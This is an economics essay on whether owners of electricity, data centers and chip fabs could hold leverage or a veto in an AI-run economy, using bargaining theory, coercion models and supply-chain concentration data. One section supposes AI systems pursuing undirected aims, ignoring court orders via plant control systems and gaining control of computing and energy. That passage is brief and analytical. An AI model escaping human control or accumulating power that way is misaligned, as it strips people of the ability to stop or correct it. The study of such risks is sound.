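# Do the owners of power plants, data centers and chip factories keep leverage over an AI-run economy?

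## What would it mean for infrastructure owners to hold a veto?

In an AI-run economy, AI systems and robots do most of the work and make most of the operating decisions, whoever legally owns the assets. No country has such an economy today. Researchers study the possibility because most people's bargaining power comes from their work, and an AI-run economy could run without it. Such an economy would still need electricity, data centers and chip factories, so the companies, governments and individuals who control them might keep a kind of power that other people had lost. The strongest form of that power is a veto, which is the ability to stop an activity by refusing.

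### Where ordinary people's power comes from

People have influence over governments and companies partly because these institutions cannot function without them. Workers can strike and customers can boycott. States need taxpayers, and they need soldiers and police who will carry out orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this dependence, along with explicit controls like voting and consumer choice, has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests, and that the dependence did so without anyone having to enforce it. AI could weaken both the dependence and the explicit controls by gradually taking over human work and thinking, the paper argues, even if no AI system seizes power.

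A recent dispute at Samsung Electronics, the South Korean company that makes more memory chips than any other, shows the power that people stand to lose. In May 2026 its unions threatened an 18-day strike during a boom in chips for AI. Samsung's first-quarter operating profit had risen roughly 750% in a year, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*, and the company agreed to a deal under which about 78,000 employees could each receive a bonus of around $370,000. Quartz (2026) put the cost at 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit. The government mediated, and had good reason to, because Samsung accounts for about 12.5% of the country's GDP and memory chips for about 35% of its exports, according to ARY News' *Samsung workers approve massive bonus deal after big AI profits*. Staff in other divisions complained that the deal favored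 the chip workers, and a smaller union of consumer electronics workers asked a court to block it. These workers had the same employer and the same right to strike, but they had less leverage because nobody urgently needed what they made.

Three months before the vote, Samsung (2026) announced that it would turn all its manufacturing into "AI-driven factories" by 2030, with AI agents handling quality control, production and logistics, and robots, including humanoids, working on the production lines. If the plan succeeds, a strike in 2031 will threaten much less of its production. The new bonus system runs for ten years, so workers may keep receiving bonuses for some time after they have lost the leverage to win another such deal.

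Taxes give people a less visible form of leverage over the government. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor (Korinek and Lockwood 2026, *The future of tax policy*), so the government has a direct interest in people having jobs and being good at them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future without that interest to today's rentier states, which are funded by oil or minerals and have less need to bargain with their citizens.

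The evidence is more mixed for the familiar claim that rulers gave ordinary men the vote because they needed them as soldiers. In *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018) tested this claim on 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, with 47 extensions of the franchise. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only during a war. They found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms, and no sign that conscript armies protect democracies from coups. The timing suggests that rulers exchanged votes for service. If they had acted out of fear of armed men, the effect should have peaked after the war, when the soldiers came home.

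Machines have already reduced governments' need for soldiers once. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), which covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000, attributes the growth of mass armies to the railroad and their decline to weapons that deliver explosives precisely from a distance. Western democracies that ended conscription did not take away their citizens' right to vote. This is somewhat reassuring, and it fits the reply to Kulveit and colleagues in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on the legal identity of AI agents, that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But those democracies still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and nobody has yet seen how a government treats voters it doesn't need at all.

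In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Growth then depends on adding more computers, and a worker earns at most what it would cost to do the same job by machine. If Q is the economy's total computing power and H is the computing power needed to replicate all human work, labor's share of income cannot exceed H / (Q + H). As Q grows and H stays fixed, that limit approaches zero. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but in his model the stoppage would have little effect. Total wages would still be higher than before AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. Restrepo concedes that this is no longer guaranteed if people have to compete with machines for some other finite input.

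This result applies to the long run, which still seems far off on the paper's numbers. At the low end of Restrepo's range for the human brain, eight billion people together perform almost 10^25 operations per second. He puts all the world's computers at 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate. Some economists and policy analysts also reject the premise. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, argues that the tax base is safe. If that is right, workers keep most of their current leverage, and it matters much less who owns the power plants.

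### Power plants, data centers and chip factories

Electricity travels from power plants to users through transmission lines, substations and local wires, often with a different owner at each step. Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited by Marciniak (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. That share is small, but the power has to arrive at a particular place at a particular moment. In West London, where data centers had taken up much of the local grid capacity, some housing developers learned from 2022 onward that they might wait until 2037 for a connection. A company that controls a substation can sometimes delay a project as effectively as one that controls a power plant.

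Data centers are the buildings where AI systems run, and they contain processors, memory, networking equipment, cooling systems and backup power. A few companies called hyperscalers, such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, own very large fleets of them. They use some of this capacity themselves and rent out the rest, including to AI developers that own few data centers or none. A hyperscaler can cut off a customer by closing its account, without touching any machines.

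Chip factories, or fabs, make the processors, which are the most expensive item in an AI data center. Most chip designers, including Nvidia, don't own fabs and send their designs to manufacturers, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. To print the finest patterns, manufacturers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes commercially. Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory chips into one AI accelerator. A leading fab costs tens of billions of dollars, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) stresses that money is not enough, because tuning the process until enough chips work takes expertise that outsiders find hard to copy.

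None of these owners can do without the others. American chip designers and cloud companies depend on Asian fabs, the fabs depend on foreign equipment and materials, and the equipment makers depend on specialized parts from several countries. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that no one in the chain is fully autonomous. Fabs and data centers also both need electricity. But some refusals would take effect much faster than others. Cutting the power stops a data center as soon as its backup runs out. If the fabs stopped shipping, every chip already in place would keep working. The AI systems would only lose the ability to expand and to replace failed chips, though this would matter more as the old processors wore out.

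### What turns ownership into leverage

Leverage is the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. Suppose a company owns the only power plant that supplies a large data center, and it demands that the data center's owner change how it uses its AI. Whether the demand succeeds depends first on each side's outside option, meaning what it can get without a deal. The data center's owner might install gas turbines on site or move the computing elsewhere. The power company might sell its electricity to someone else. If the power company has other buyers and the data center has no other supplier, the power company is in a strong position.

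An infrastructure owner's veto is strong only during the replacement time, which is the time needed to bring a working substitute into use. If turbines take three years to arrive, the power company has about three years of leverage, or less if the data center's owner expected the dispute and ordered early.

In this example the plant is a chokepoint, an input that production cannot do without, that few parties control, and that is slow or costly to replace. Electricity in general easily meets only the first of these conditions, because many companies generate it, so a plant can be a chokepoint for one customer without mattering to the country as a whole. Akimitsu (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) measures how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is but gives electricity no score, because new data centers are held up by a queue for grid connections rather than by any one seller's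 market share.

The example also assumes that the power company can shut its plant down. Legal title, the ownership that the law recognizes, doesn't guarantee this. To have leverage, an owner needs operational control, which is the practical ability to run, redirect or stop the plant, or at least the obedience of whoever has that control. Shareholders hold the title and the control room staff have operational control, but normally nobody notices the difference because the staff follow instructions. It becomes obvious when strikers occupy a factory or an army takes over a refinery. Governments can face the same problem. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that a state may keep its legal authority over the AI used in hospitals, schools and policing while lacking the technical capacity to check it.

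### A high price, a concession and a veto

Wealth alone would not give these owners a veto. In Restrepo's model, the owners of computing power end up with nearly all income, but none of them could stop anything, because the model assumes competitive markets in which a buyer whom one owner turns away can go to another. Market power raises owners' income further, but higher income still doesn't show that they have a veto. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the AI owner's income settles near an eighth of output when its markup stays fixed, and approaches half when its pricing power and the AI sector's share of the economy both grow.

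Conversely, an input can earn very little and still be able to halt a great deal of production. Akimitsu uses a standard result from cost theory. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. When an input is a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 0.1%. Gallium, a metal recovered as a by-product of refining aluminum ore, is one such input. The seller cannot extract much by raising the price per gram slightly, but a manufacturer that can get no gallium cannot make the product at any price. Akimitsu concludes that the danger lies in losing the supply, and that spending on an input is a poor guide to that danger.

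A concession falls between the two. The Samsung workers won one by credibly threatening a costly 18-day strike, and did not need the power to close down the chip industry. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, an essential input to chipmaking. It put the metal under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. The restrictions caused alarm and the price outside China rose sharply, but chipmakers kept making chips.

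Infrastructure owners hold a veto only if their refusal covers every source the other side can reach, lasts longer than the other side's stocks and patience, and has someone to carry it out. They must also be willing to bear the cost, since an owner who shuts down a plant loses its income. Each veto covers something specific. A local utility may have one over a single data center, and ASML may have one over new factories for the most advanced chips. A veto over the whole economy would require far more. For electricity, a great many owners would have to act together, or a government would have to act for them.

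### Whom the AI systems work for

The meaning of a veto also depends on who is on the other side, and that depends on whom the AI systems serve.

The AI systems might work for the owners of the infrastructure. The owners would then have no conflict with the AI, and they would hold their veto over everyone else, including customers, governments, and the people whose work they no longer buy. Automation would make this veto easier to use. Today, an executive who wanted to cut off a city would need engineers to do it, and they could refuse. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this outcome, in which power is concentrated among a few humans, from one in which it passes to AI systems. The owners' veto would protect most people only if the owners were accountable to them in some way.

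The AI systems might instead work for rival firms or states. The infrastructure owner is then a supplier to a possibly hostile customer, and a veto means being able to halt the customer's AI by withholding power, computing time or chips. This situation is the closest to present-day business and diplomacy, except that the rival could have its AI systems work on finding a substitute, so its alternative to a deal would improve with every month of the dispute. A single company can be in both situations at once. Google, for example, runs its own AI in its own data centers and rents computing power to competing developers.

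The remaining possibility is that AI systems pursue aims that no human directs. Korinek and Lockwood describe a hypothetical stage at which AI systems run AI companies by themselves and reinvest most of the surplus in data centers and power plants, leaving little profit to tax. A veto would then mean that people could still stop the machines. Legal ownership would count for little, because a court order works only if somebody or something carries it out, and the plant's own control system might not. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, counts control of computing and energy technologies as a form of power in its own right, and in this situation the AI systems might already have it. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that ownership alone would keep humans in charge of a competitive AI economy, even if they owned all of it at the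 start.

An economy could also move from one of these situations to another without any sale or seizure of the owners' shares. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that even AI systems that faithfully serve their users and developers could gain control, because people would keep choosing to hand them more decisions.

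## How much can the owner of a bottleneck demand?

An owner who threatens to cut off electricity or chips wants a higher price, a share of the profits or a say in how the buyer uses its AI, and usually hopes not to have to carry out the threat. The most the owner can get is whatever the buyer would lose by refusing, and bargaining theory explains why the owner often has to settle for less.

### Two parties and what they can fall back on

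Suppose a data center earns $100 million a month when it has power, and only one power plant can supply it. The plant could sell the same electricity to the grid for $10 million. While the two sides argue, the plant sells to the grid and the data center sits idle, so a deal would make them $90 million a month better off in total. The standard prediction, the Nash bargaining solution, is that each side gets what it would have without a deal plus half of this gain. The plant would get $55 million a month and the data center $45 million.

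The plant can demand less if the data center can earn money without it. If the data center can run some of its machines on its own gas turbines and earn $40 million a month during the dispute, a deal adds only $50 million to what the two sides would earn without one, and the plant's take drops to $35 million. If the data center had enough turbines to earn $80 million, the plant would get just $15 million, little more than the grid would have paid.

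How much a party can demand also depends on whether it can use its fallback while negotiating. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, illustrates this with the sale of a house. The seller can live in the house while she haggles, so she has that benefit for as long as the talks last. But she can take another buyer's offer only by ending the talks, so that offer improves her deal with the first buyer only if it beats what she would have got from him anyway. Economists call this the outside option principle.

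In the power plant example, the data center's fallback might be to move its computing to another region permanently. If the move would earn it $40 million a month, the plant's owner can ignore the threat, since the data center already gets $45 million from the deal. If the move would earn it $80 million, the owner has to match that, leaving the owner $20 million.

| What the data center could earn without the plant ($ million a month) | Plant's take if the data center can earn this during the talks | Plant's take if the data center must end the talks to earn it |
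| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 55 | 55 |
| 40 | 35 | 55 |
| 80 | 15 | 20 |

Some experimental evidence supports the distinction. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton had students at the London School of Economics bargain with outside options, and Wickelgren reports that the principle predicted the results much better than splitting the difference did. For a power company, a customer's turbines are therefore a bigger problem than an equally profitable plan to relocate.

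The even split also depends on both sides being equally patient. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, model a negotiation as a series of offers and counter-offers, in which each side values a deal less the later it comes. When the offers follow each other quickly, each side's share of the gain equals the other side's discount rate divided by the sum of the two rates. An AI company racing its competitors to train a better model is likely to be less patient than a power plant's owner. If the company discounts the future at 20% a year and the owner at 5%, the owner gets 20/25, or 80%, of the gain.

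A second customer helps the owner too, though perhaps less than one would expect. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea consider a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. The principle predicts that the buyer with the higher valuation wins and pays half of that valuation or all of the rival's, whichever is larger. If one data center values a block of power at 100 and another at 30, the price is 50, as if the second did not exist. If the second values it at 70, the price is 70. Abreu and Manea show that other results are possible, even with patient and rational players. The seller might get anything from 50 to 100, and the parties might waste time before they agree.

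### Controlling most of the supply

Few owners control all of an input, and a buyer who loses one supplier can turn to the rest. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) measures an owner's power as the gap between what the buyer earns with access to the owner's supply and what it earns without it, after rearranging its purchases as well as it can. The total cost to the buyer of everything the owner demands, including political favors, cannot exceed this gap. The paper is about great powers that threaten to withhold goods or financial services from other countries, but the same calculation applies to a company.

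The central step is to ask how much more expensive a basket of inputs becomes when one supplier drops out. Let w be that supplier's controlled share of spending on the basket, and let s be the elasticity of substitution between suppliers, with s greater than 1. The price index of the basket, which is the cost of getting the same useful amount from whatever remains, rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − w))^(1 / (s − 1))

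This follows from how the model adds up prices. The price index is a sum raised to the power 1/(1 − s), and each supplier contributes to that sum in proportion to its share of spending. Removing a supplier with share w leaves a fraction 1 − w of the sum. If the suppliers are close substitutes, s is high and the exponent is close to zero, so losing one raises the price index only slightly.

| Controlled share w | Price factor at s = 6 | Price factor at s = 1.78 |
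| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 1.46 | 11 |
| 0.90 | 1.58 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 1.82 | 47 |
| 0.99 | 2.51 | 367 |

The last few percentage points of market share give a supplier far more leverage than the earlier ones. The same three economists argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026) that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of a dominant supplier's pressure if an alternative has even 10% of the market. Most of the dominant supplier's loss of leverage comes as the alternative grows from 1% to 10%, and further growth has less effect. A small rival fab or independent power supplier could therefore reduce an owner's leverage by much more than its size suggests.

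Clayton and colleagues chose values of 6 for goods and non-financial services and 1.78 for finance, based on earlier estimates. Neither value describes chips or electricity. Their model covers the medium run, when buyers have had time to adjust, and leaves out the time it takes to build new capacity. They also assume that the target is too small to affect prices. That assumption might be reasonable if TSMC refused to serve one minor customer. If it refused everyone, the remaining manufacturers would have far more orders than they could fill, and the cost would be much higher than the formula gives.

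TSMC does roughly 90% of advanced packaging, by Akimitsu's figures. Losing it would make packaging 58% more expensive at the higher of the two elasticities, and nineteen times as expensive at the lower. Market share alone is therefore a poor measure of how much TSMC could demand. The lower elasticity is probably the better guide for the first months after a refusal, when customers could hardly switch.

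A higher price index gives the supplier more leverage if the buyer spends more on the basket. In Clayton and colleagues' main calibration, a 1% rise in a producer's overall input costs lowers its profit by about 4%. If a producer spends 5% of its input budget on a basket it cannot source at home, and loses a supplier with a 90% share of that basket, its profit falls by about 9% when s is 6 and by about 45% when s is 1.78. A buyer might make large concessions to avoid the bigger loss, but it could also refuse and survive.

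*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) includes a case of total dependence, in which an industry can produce nothing without one country's input. That country makes a final offer, and the industry will accept any demand that costs no more than its entire profit. This is the most an owner can take, and it can take this much only if it completely controls the input and can make its offer final. Real owners often can't make their offers final.

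### When a cheap part stops a factory

As Akimitsu's gallium calculation showed, a price rise barely affects a manufacturer when the input makes up a tiny share of its costs. The manufacturer can therefore outbid almost anyone for the remaining supply, which protects it as long as there is some left to buy.

Carmakers lost that protection in October 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese parent, Wingtech, makes basic chips for uses such as LED lighting and airbag electronics. The United States had extended export restrictions on Wingtech to its subsidiaries. The Dutch government then took control of Nexperia, and China blocked exports from the company's assembly plant in Dongguan, according to Automotive Report's *A crisis at chipmaker Nexperia sent automakers scrambling*. Nexperia had just 5% of the market for discrete automotive chips, which each perform one function. Honda still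 halved production at its Ontario plant, according to Caixin Global's *China Netherlands tussle over Nexperia threatens global auto supply chain* (2025).

With a controlled share of 5%, the formula gives a price increase of about 1% at the higher elasticity and 7% at the lower one. The formula fails here because it assumes a much longer adjustment period than the days or weeks Honda had. Carmakers commonly have two suppliers for cheap, standardized parts, as S&P Global noted during the dispute, but a second supplier helps only if it can deliver the right part before stocks run out. By November the White House was saying China would ease the ban. A short replacement time would have limited the leverage from controlling Nexperia's parts over a year, but that control still gave considerable leverage over two weeks.

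A company's size and its reputation for advanced technology are poor guides to its leverage. Mertens, in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability*, argues that chokepoints belong to particular products, since a firm may sell one product that customers cannot replace and another that they easily can. Mertens names four conditions that produce chokepoints: international network effects, technological advantages, localized raw materials, and monopsony (a market with a single dominant buyer). ASML's EUV machines are an obvious case of technological advantage. A gas-fired power plant fits none of the four very well, and its leverage over a data center comes mostly from its location and connection.

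Progress elsewhere in the economy can also make a bottleneck more valuable. Jones and Tonetti, who study automation and growth, use the term "weak links" for inputs that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them. If AI systems doubled a data center's output without changing its electricity use, a one-day power cut would destroy twice as much output. The power company would gain leverage without doing anything, but the data center's owner would also have more reason to install its own turbines.

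### Several owners who can each say no

The half-and-half rule fails when an AI company needs several owners at once. If the fab took half of the gain and the power company took the other half, the AI company would have nothing. Such claims can easily exceed the total gain. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) models bargaining over international agreements among 80 economies and finds that equal splits in each pair would produce claims worth nine times the total gains.

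The Shapley value avoids this problem. If the parties arrive one by one and each receives whatever its arrival adds to the total, a party's Shapley value is the average of what it receives over all possible orders. With one AI operator, one fab and one power supplier, all indispensable, nothing is produced until the last of them arrives, so the last receives everything. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the total.

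If there is a second power supplier that could do the whole job by itself, a power supplier adds something only when it arrives after the operator and the fab but before its competitor. This happens in 2 of the 24 possible orders, so each power supplier gets 1/12 and the power side gets 1/6 in total. The operator and the fab get 5/12 each. With ten power suppliers, the power side would get 1/66, or about 1.5%. Its share shrinks because the operator and the fab can do without any one power company, even though they still need electricity.

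Another solution concept, the core, is harsher on suppliers that have competitors. The core is the set of all divisions of the gains that no group of parties could improve on by leaving and dealing among themselves. If there are two capable power suppliers, both get nothing in the core, because if either asked for a positive amount, the other parties could drop it and use its competitor. The operator and the fab then share all the gains, and any split between them is in the core.

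If the two power suppliers merged, or could trust each other to refuse together, they would be indispensable again and their joint Shapley share would rise from 1/6 to 1/3. But if there were only one power supplier and it merged with the only fab, their joint share would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, because two separate refusals would become one. Owners gain from combining with their substitutes but, by this measure, lose from combining with owners of other things the operator needs.

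*Investment Options and Bargaining Power* (Hubert and Ikonnikova, 2009) tested these ideas on the pipelines that carry Russian gas to Europe. It calculated each country's share of the profit, first with the existing pipelines and then with the option of building new ones. With only the existing pipelines, Russia got 57%, Ukraine 32% and Belarus 11%. Ukraine and Belarus competed to carry the gas, but neither had room for all of it, so the competition was weak and Russia got only 7 percentage points more than it would have against a single transit country. Competition would also be weak between two power companies that could each supply half of a data center's electricity.

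The option of building new pipelines raised Russia's share to 82% and cut Ukraine's to 10%, even though none of the pipelines would have been worth building if everyone cooperated. The most expensive project, the Nord Stream pipeline through the Baltic Sea, had more effect than all the others combined, because Russia needed no transit country's permission to build it. A route around Ukraine that required the consent of several other countries did little for Russia, because it would have had to share the gains with them. Similarly, an AI company that can build its own generators is in a better position than one whose alternative is a new transmission line that needs the agreement of everyone along the route.

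New pipelines take years to build, so Hubert and Ikonnikova average the two situations. If a substitute takes τ years to build and the parties discount the future at a rate r, today's situation gets a weight of 1 − (1 + r)^(−τ), and the situation with the substitute gets the rest. With a four-year delay and a 10% discount rate, today's situation gets a weight of 32%, which puts Ukraine's share at about 17%. At a 30% discount rate, the weight would be 65%. The owners of existing plants therefore have more leverage over an impatient AI company than over a patient one, even if both would need four years to replace the plants.

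Hubert and Ikonnikova also compared their predictions with the transit agreements in force around 2001. The Shapley value matched the shares of Ukraine and Belarus surprisingly well, while the nucleolus, here the center of the core, predicted smaller shares than both countries received. They call the evidence tentative because it depends on guesses about what gas prices would have been without exports to Europe. Still, it suggests that an owner with a competitor keeps some leverage, contrary to the core's prediction for identical suppliers.

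An indispensable party can also have very little at stake. In *Links Are Not Enough*, Kazakhstan is nearly as indispensable to the agreement as Japan, but if the members divided the value in proportion to their stakes, Kazakhstan would receive only 0.3% of it, against a Shapley share of 3.7%. A small payment would buy its consent, yet *Links Are Not Enough* finds that parties in this position are the most likely to refuse. In the AI supply chain, the equivalent might be the maker of a minor chemical, or a landowner whose field lies between a power plant and a data center.

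### Separate prices for things that buyers need together

The owners' demands can also shrink the total to be divided, which we have treated as fixed so far. Antoine Augustin Cournot showed this in 1838 with the example of brass, which requires both copper and zinc, each sold by a separate monopolist. Each monopolist raises its price without caring that the higher price of brass also reduces the other's sales.

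Suppose three monopolists supply the chips, the power and the buildings for AI computing, and their costs are zero. At a total price P, customers buy 1 − P units. Each owner sets a price p to maximize p × (1 − P), taking the other two prices as given. Each owner's best price equals the quantity sold, so p = 1 − 3p and each charges 0.25. The total price is 0.75, customers buy 0.25 units and the three owners together earn 0.1875. A single owner of all three inputs would charge a lower total price, 0.5, sell 0.5 units and earn more, 0.25. With n separate owners the total price is n/(n + 1), and each additional monopolist raises that price and lowers the owners' combined profit.

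This gives the owners a reason to merge, as *The Incentive for Vertical Integration* notes in its account of Cournot's result. They might also avoid the problem without merging. In Cournot's model, each owner sets a price that customers can only accept or refuse. *Complementary Monopolies and Bargaining* instead models owners who offer a schedule of quantities and payments and then negotiate with each producer. In that model, output is the same as if one monopolist sold all the inputs as a bundle.

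*Pricing of Complements in the U.S. Freight Railroads* tests this on American coal shipments by comparing routes where one railroad owns the whole line with routes where two railroads each own a section. It finds no higher prices on the divided routes. Like coal shippers, large data centers and chip designers mostly buy through negotiated contracts, so their suppliers may well avoid the worst of Cournot's problem. That would help output, but it would not protect customers from monopoly prices.

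### Would the owner really do it?

A buyer can dismiss an owner's threat as "mere bombast", in the words of Binmore and colleagues, unless carrying it out would be in the owner's interest. An owner who cuts off a customer loses sales and makes other customers wonder whether they will be next. The owner of a chip factory also still has to pay for machines worth billions of dollars.

How much each side loses by waiting can matter more than how much is at stake. In one model that Binmore and colleagues discuss, each side loses a fixed sum for every period without a deal, and the side with the smaller loss gets all or nearly all of the surplus, however small the difference. Real disputes are less extreme, but the model helps explain why a power plant's owner is in such a strong position if the plant can sell to the grid. The owner of a plant built for one data center and connected to no one else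 may need a deal as badly as the customer does. Debt weakens an owner's position further. Under a typical debt contract, the lender can take control of a business that misses its payments, so a heavily indebted owner could lose the plant by shutting it down.

An owner that cuts off one customer will also have to deal with any others the cut-off hurts. Russia found it hard to keep Ukraine cut off even though it had most of the gas. In January 2006 it reduced its deliveries by the amount meant for Ukraine's own use. Ukraine took gas from the export pipelines instead, and Russia soon backed down under pressure from customers further west. A second dispute stopped gas on the main export route for two weeks in January 2009, and Hubert and Ikonnikova write that it damaged a reputation for reliability that Russia had built over four decades.

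Contracts limit threats further, at least where courts enforce them. One of Russia's export pipelines crossed Poland, but Hubert and Ikonnikova assumed that Poland could not block the gas, because long-term agreements and constitutional protections secured Russia's access. In 2007 Polish courts stopped the company that owned the Polish section from raising its transit rates by even 2%. Ukraine and Belarus had no such lasting settlement with Russia and bargained constantly over prices. A data center with a twenty-year power contract and a reliable court is protected from its power supplier in the same way, provided that no government intervenes.

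When owners try to refuse together, each also has a reason to defect, because a defector can charge a very high price while the others hold out. If a group controls 99% of an input and members holding 9% of the input defect, the formula gives a fall in the price factor from 2.51 to 1.58 at an elasticity of 6, and from 367 to 19 at 1.78. The remaining members keep losing money even though their threat is now much weaker.

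Even a successful threat leads customers to prepare for the next one. After Western countries reacted to its 2014 invasion of Crimea, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Chinese companies responded to American export controls on semiconductors by spending more on research.

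A dominant supplier may do better by asking for less. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' theory, countries that expect a dominant power to demand as much as it can will stop using its financial services, even though their own substitutes are worse. If the dominant power can commit to taking only part of the gains, the countries keep buying and both sides are better off. So the owner of a chip factory or a power network would probably earn more over ten years by demanding less than the most a customer would accept today. An owner who expects to become replaceable soon has less reason to hold back.

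Owners can also use their leverage to prevent substitutes from appearing. Clayton and colleagues give the example of American pressure on companies to give up equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Each company that gives in considers only its own costs, but the technology becomes less useful as fewer companies use it, so the rest become easier to pressure. A chip supplier that persuaded its customers one by one to avoid a competitor's processors could gain in the same way, because fewer people would write software for those processors.

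A government cares about all of its industries, so a threat against one can win a concession on another. The United States could ask ASML to stop selling advanced machines to China, but if it asks the Dutch government to forbid the sales, it can also threaten other Dutch industries.

### Hold-up and buying the supplier

A buyer is often most vulnerable after it has invested. Before an AI company builds a data center, it can choose among many sites and power companies. Afterwards it has billions of dollars of equipment in one place, and the local power company may be able to reopen the terms. Economists call this hold-up. Ronald Coase and Oliver Williamson wrote about related problems before Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a formal theory in the 1980s.

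In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2016) explains the theory with the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two companies sign a long-term contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal, but no contract can cover everything. Ten years later, ash content turns out to matter, and the contract doesn't mention it. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, so the mine can supply it and demand a very high price for switching to cleaner coal.

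The mine's owner has this power because they can decide every question the contract leaves open. Hart calls the rights to make these decisions residual control rights, and he and Grossman essentially defined ownership as having them. A data center's power contract might similarly leave open who loses supply first in a heat wave, or whether the customer may double its demand when better chips arrive. If AI were changing the economy quickly, contracts would probably leave more questions open, and owning the plants would be worth more.

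The power plant's owner can protect himself by buying the mine in advance. He can then order the mine's manager to supply clean coal, and replace him if he refuses. An AI company can protect itself similarly by owning its generators or designing its own chips. Each such step removes one independent owner who could have refused to supply it. The leverage over everyone else remains, but the company that uses the AI now holds it.

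Integration weakens the former owner's incentive to improve the asset. A mine manager who owns the mine profits from any better method of digging that he invents. Once he is an employee, the new owner can dismiss him and use the method anyway, so he has less reason to look for one. Under Hart's theory, whoever makes the most important investment should therefore own the asset, according to Social Science Space's summary of his work. This is an argument against an AI company buying TSMC, even if it could afford to, because a fab's value depends heavily on the continuing efforts of the people who improve its processes.

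Hart adds that the power plant's owner gains little from owning the mine if only the current manager can run it. The owner couldn't credibly threaten to replace him, so if he threatened to leave, the owner would have to bargain with him much as it had with the old mining company. If AI systems run a plant, its owner may likewise have nobody to replace them with.

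## Which parts of the chip, data center and power chain are hard to replace?

A chipmaker that loses access to ASML has no alternative supplier, whereas an AI developer that loses its cloud provider can look for another. Akimitsu compares the layers of the supply chain by the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure how far a few suppliers dominate a market.

The index is the sum of the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal suppliers score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce it. US agencies treat a market that scores above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

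| Layer | Leading share | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cobalt refining | 79% (China) | 6,241 | 1.6 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.02 |
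| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

The scores are slightly low by design because Akimitsu leaves small suppliers out of the sum when a source lumps them together. The packaging score of 8,100, for example, comes from TSMC's share alone.

### Data centers and accelerators

People who use AI models have plenty of choice. On OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to models from many developers, no provider had more than 19% of usage in July 2026. But competing models may run in the same company's cloud or on the same company's chips, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*. A business that switches models to escape one supplier may therefore still depend on that supplier's cloud or chips.

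The cloud score of 1,410 is also fairly low. Akimitsu calculates it from revenue, so it leaves out the computers that hyperscalers use for their own products. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

A customer with ordinary needs can probably find data center space with another provider, but a developer that rents one of the largest sites might not, because very few sites are that big. The record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The building itself is easier to replace than the large grid connection and the many accelerators it needs, both of which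 are scarce.

Nvidia designs most of the accelerators, though estimates of its share differ. Akimitsu reports that a single firm supplies about 86% of them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts Nvidia's share at about half of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025, and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Nvidia said it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, which fits the lower estimate reasonably well, since older chips and Chinese sales would account for much of the rest. The 86% figure probably leaves out many of the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers.

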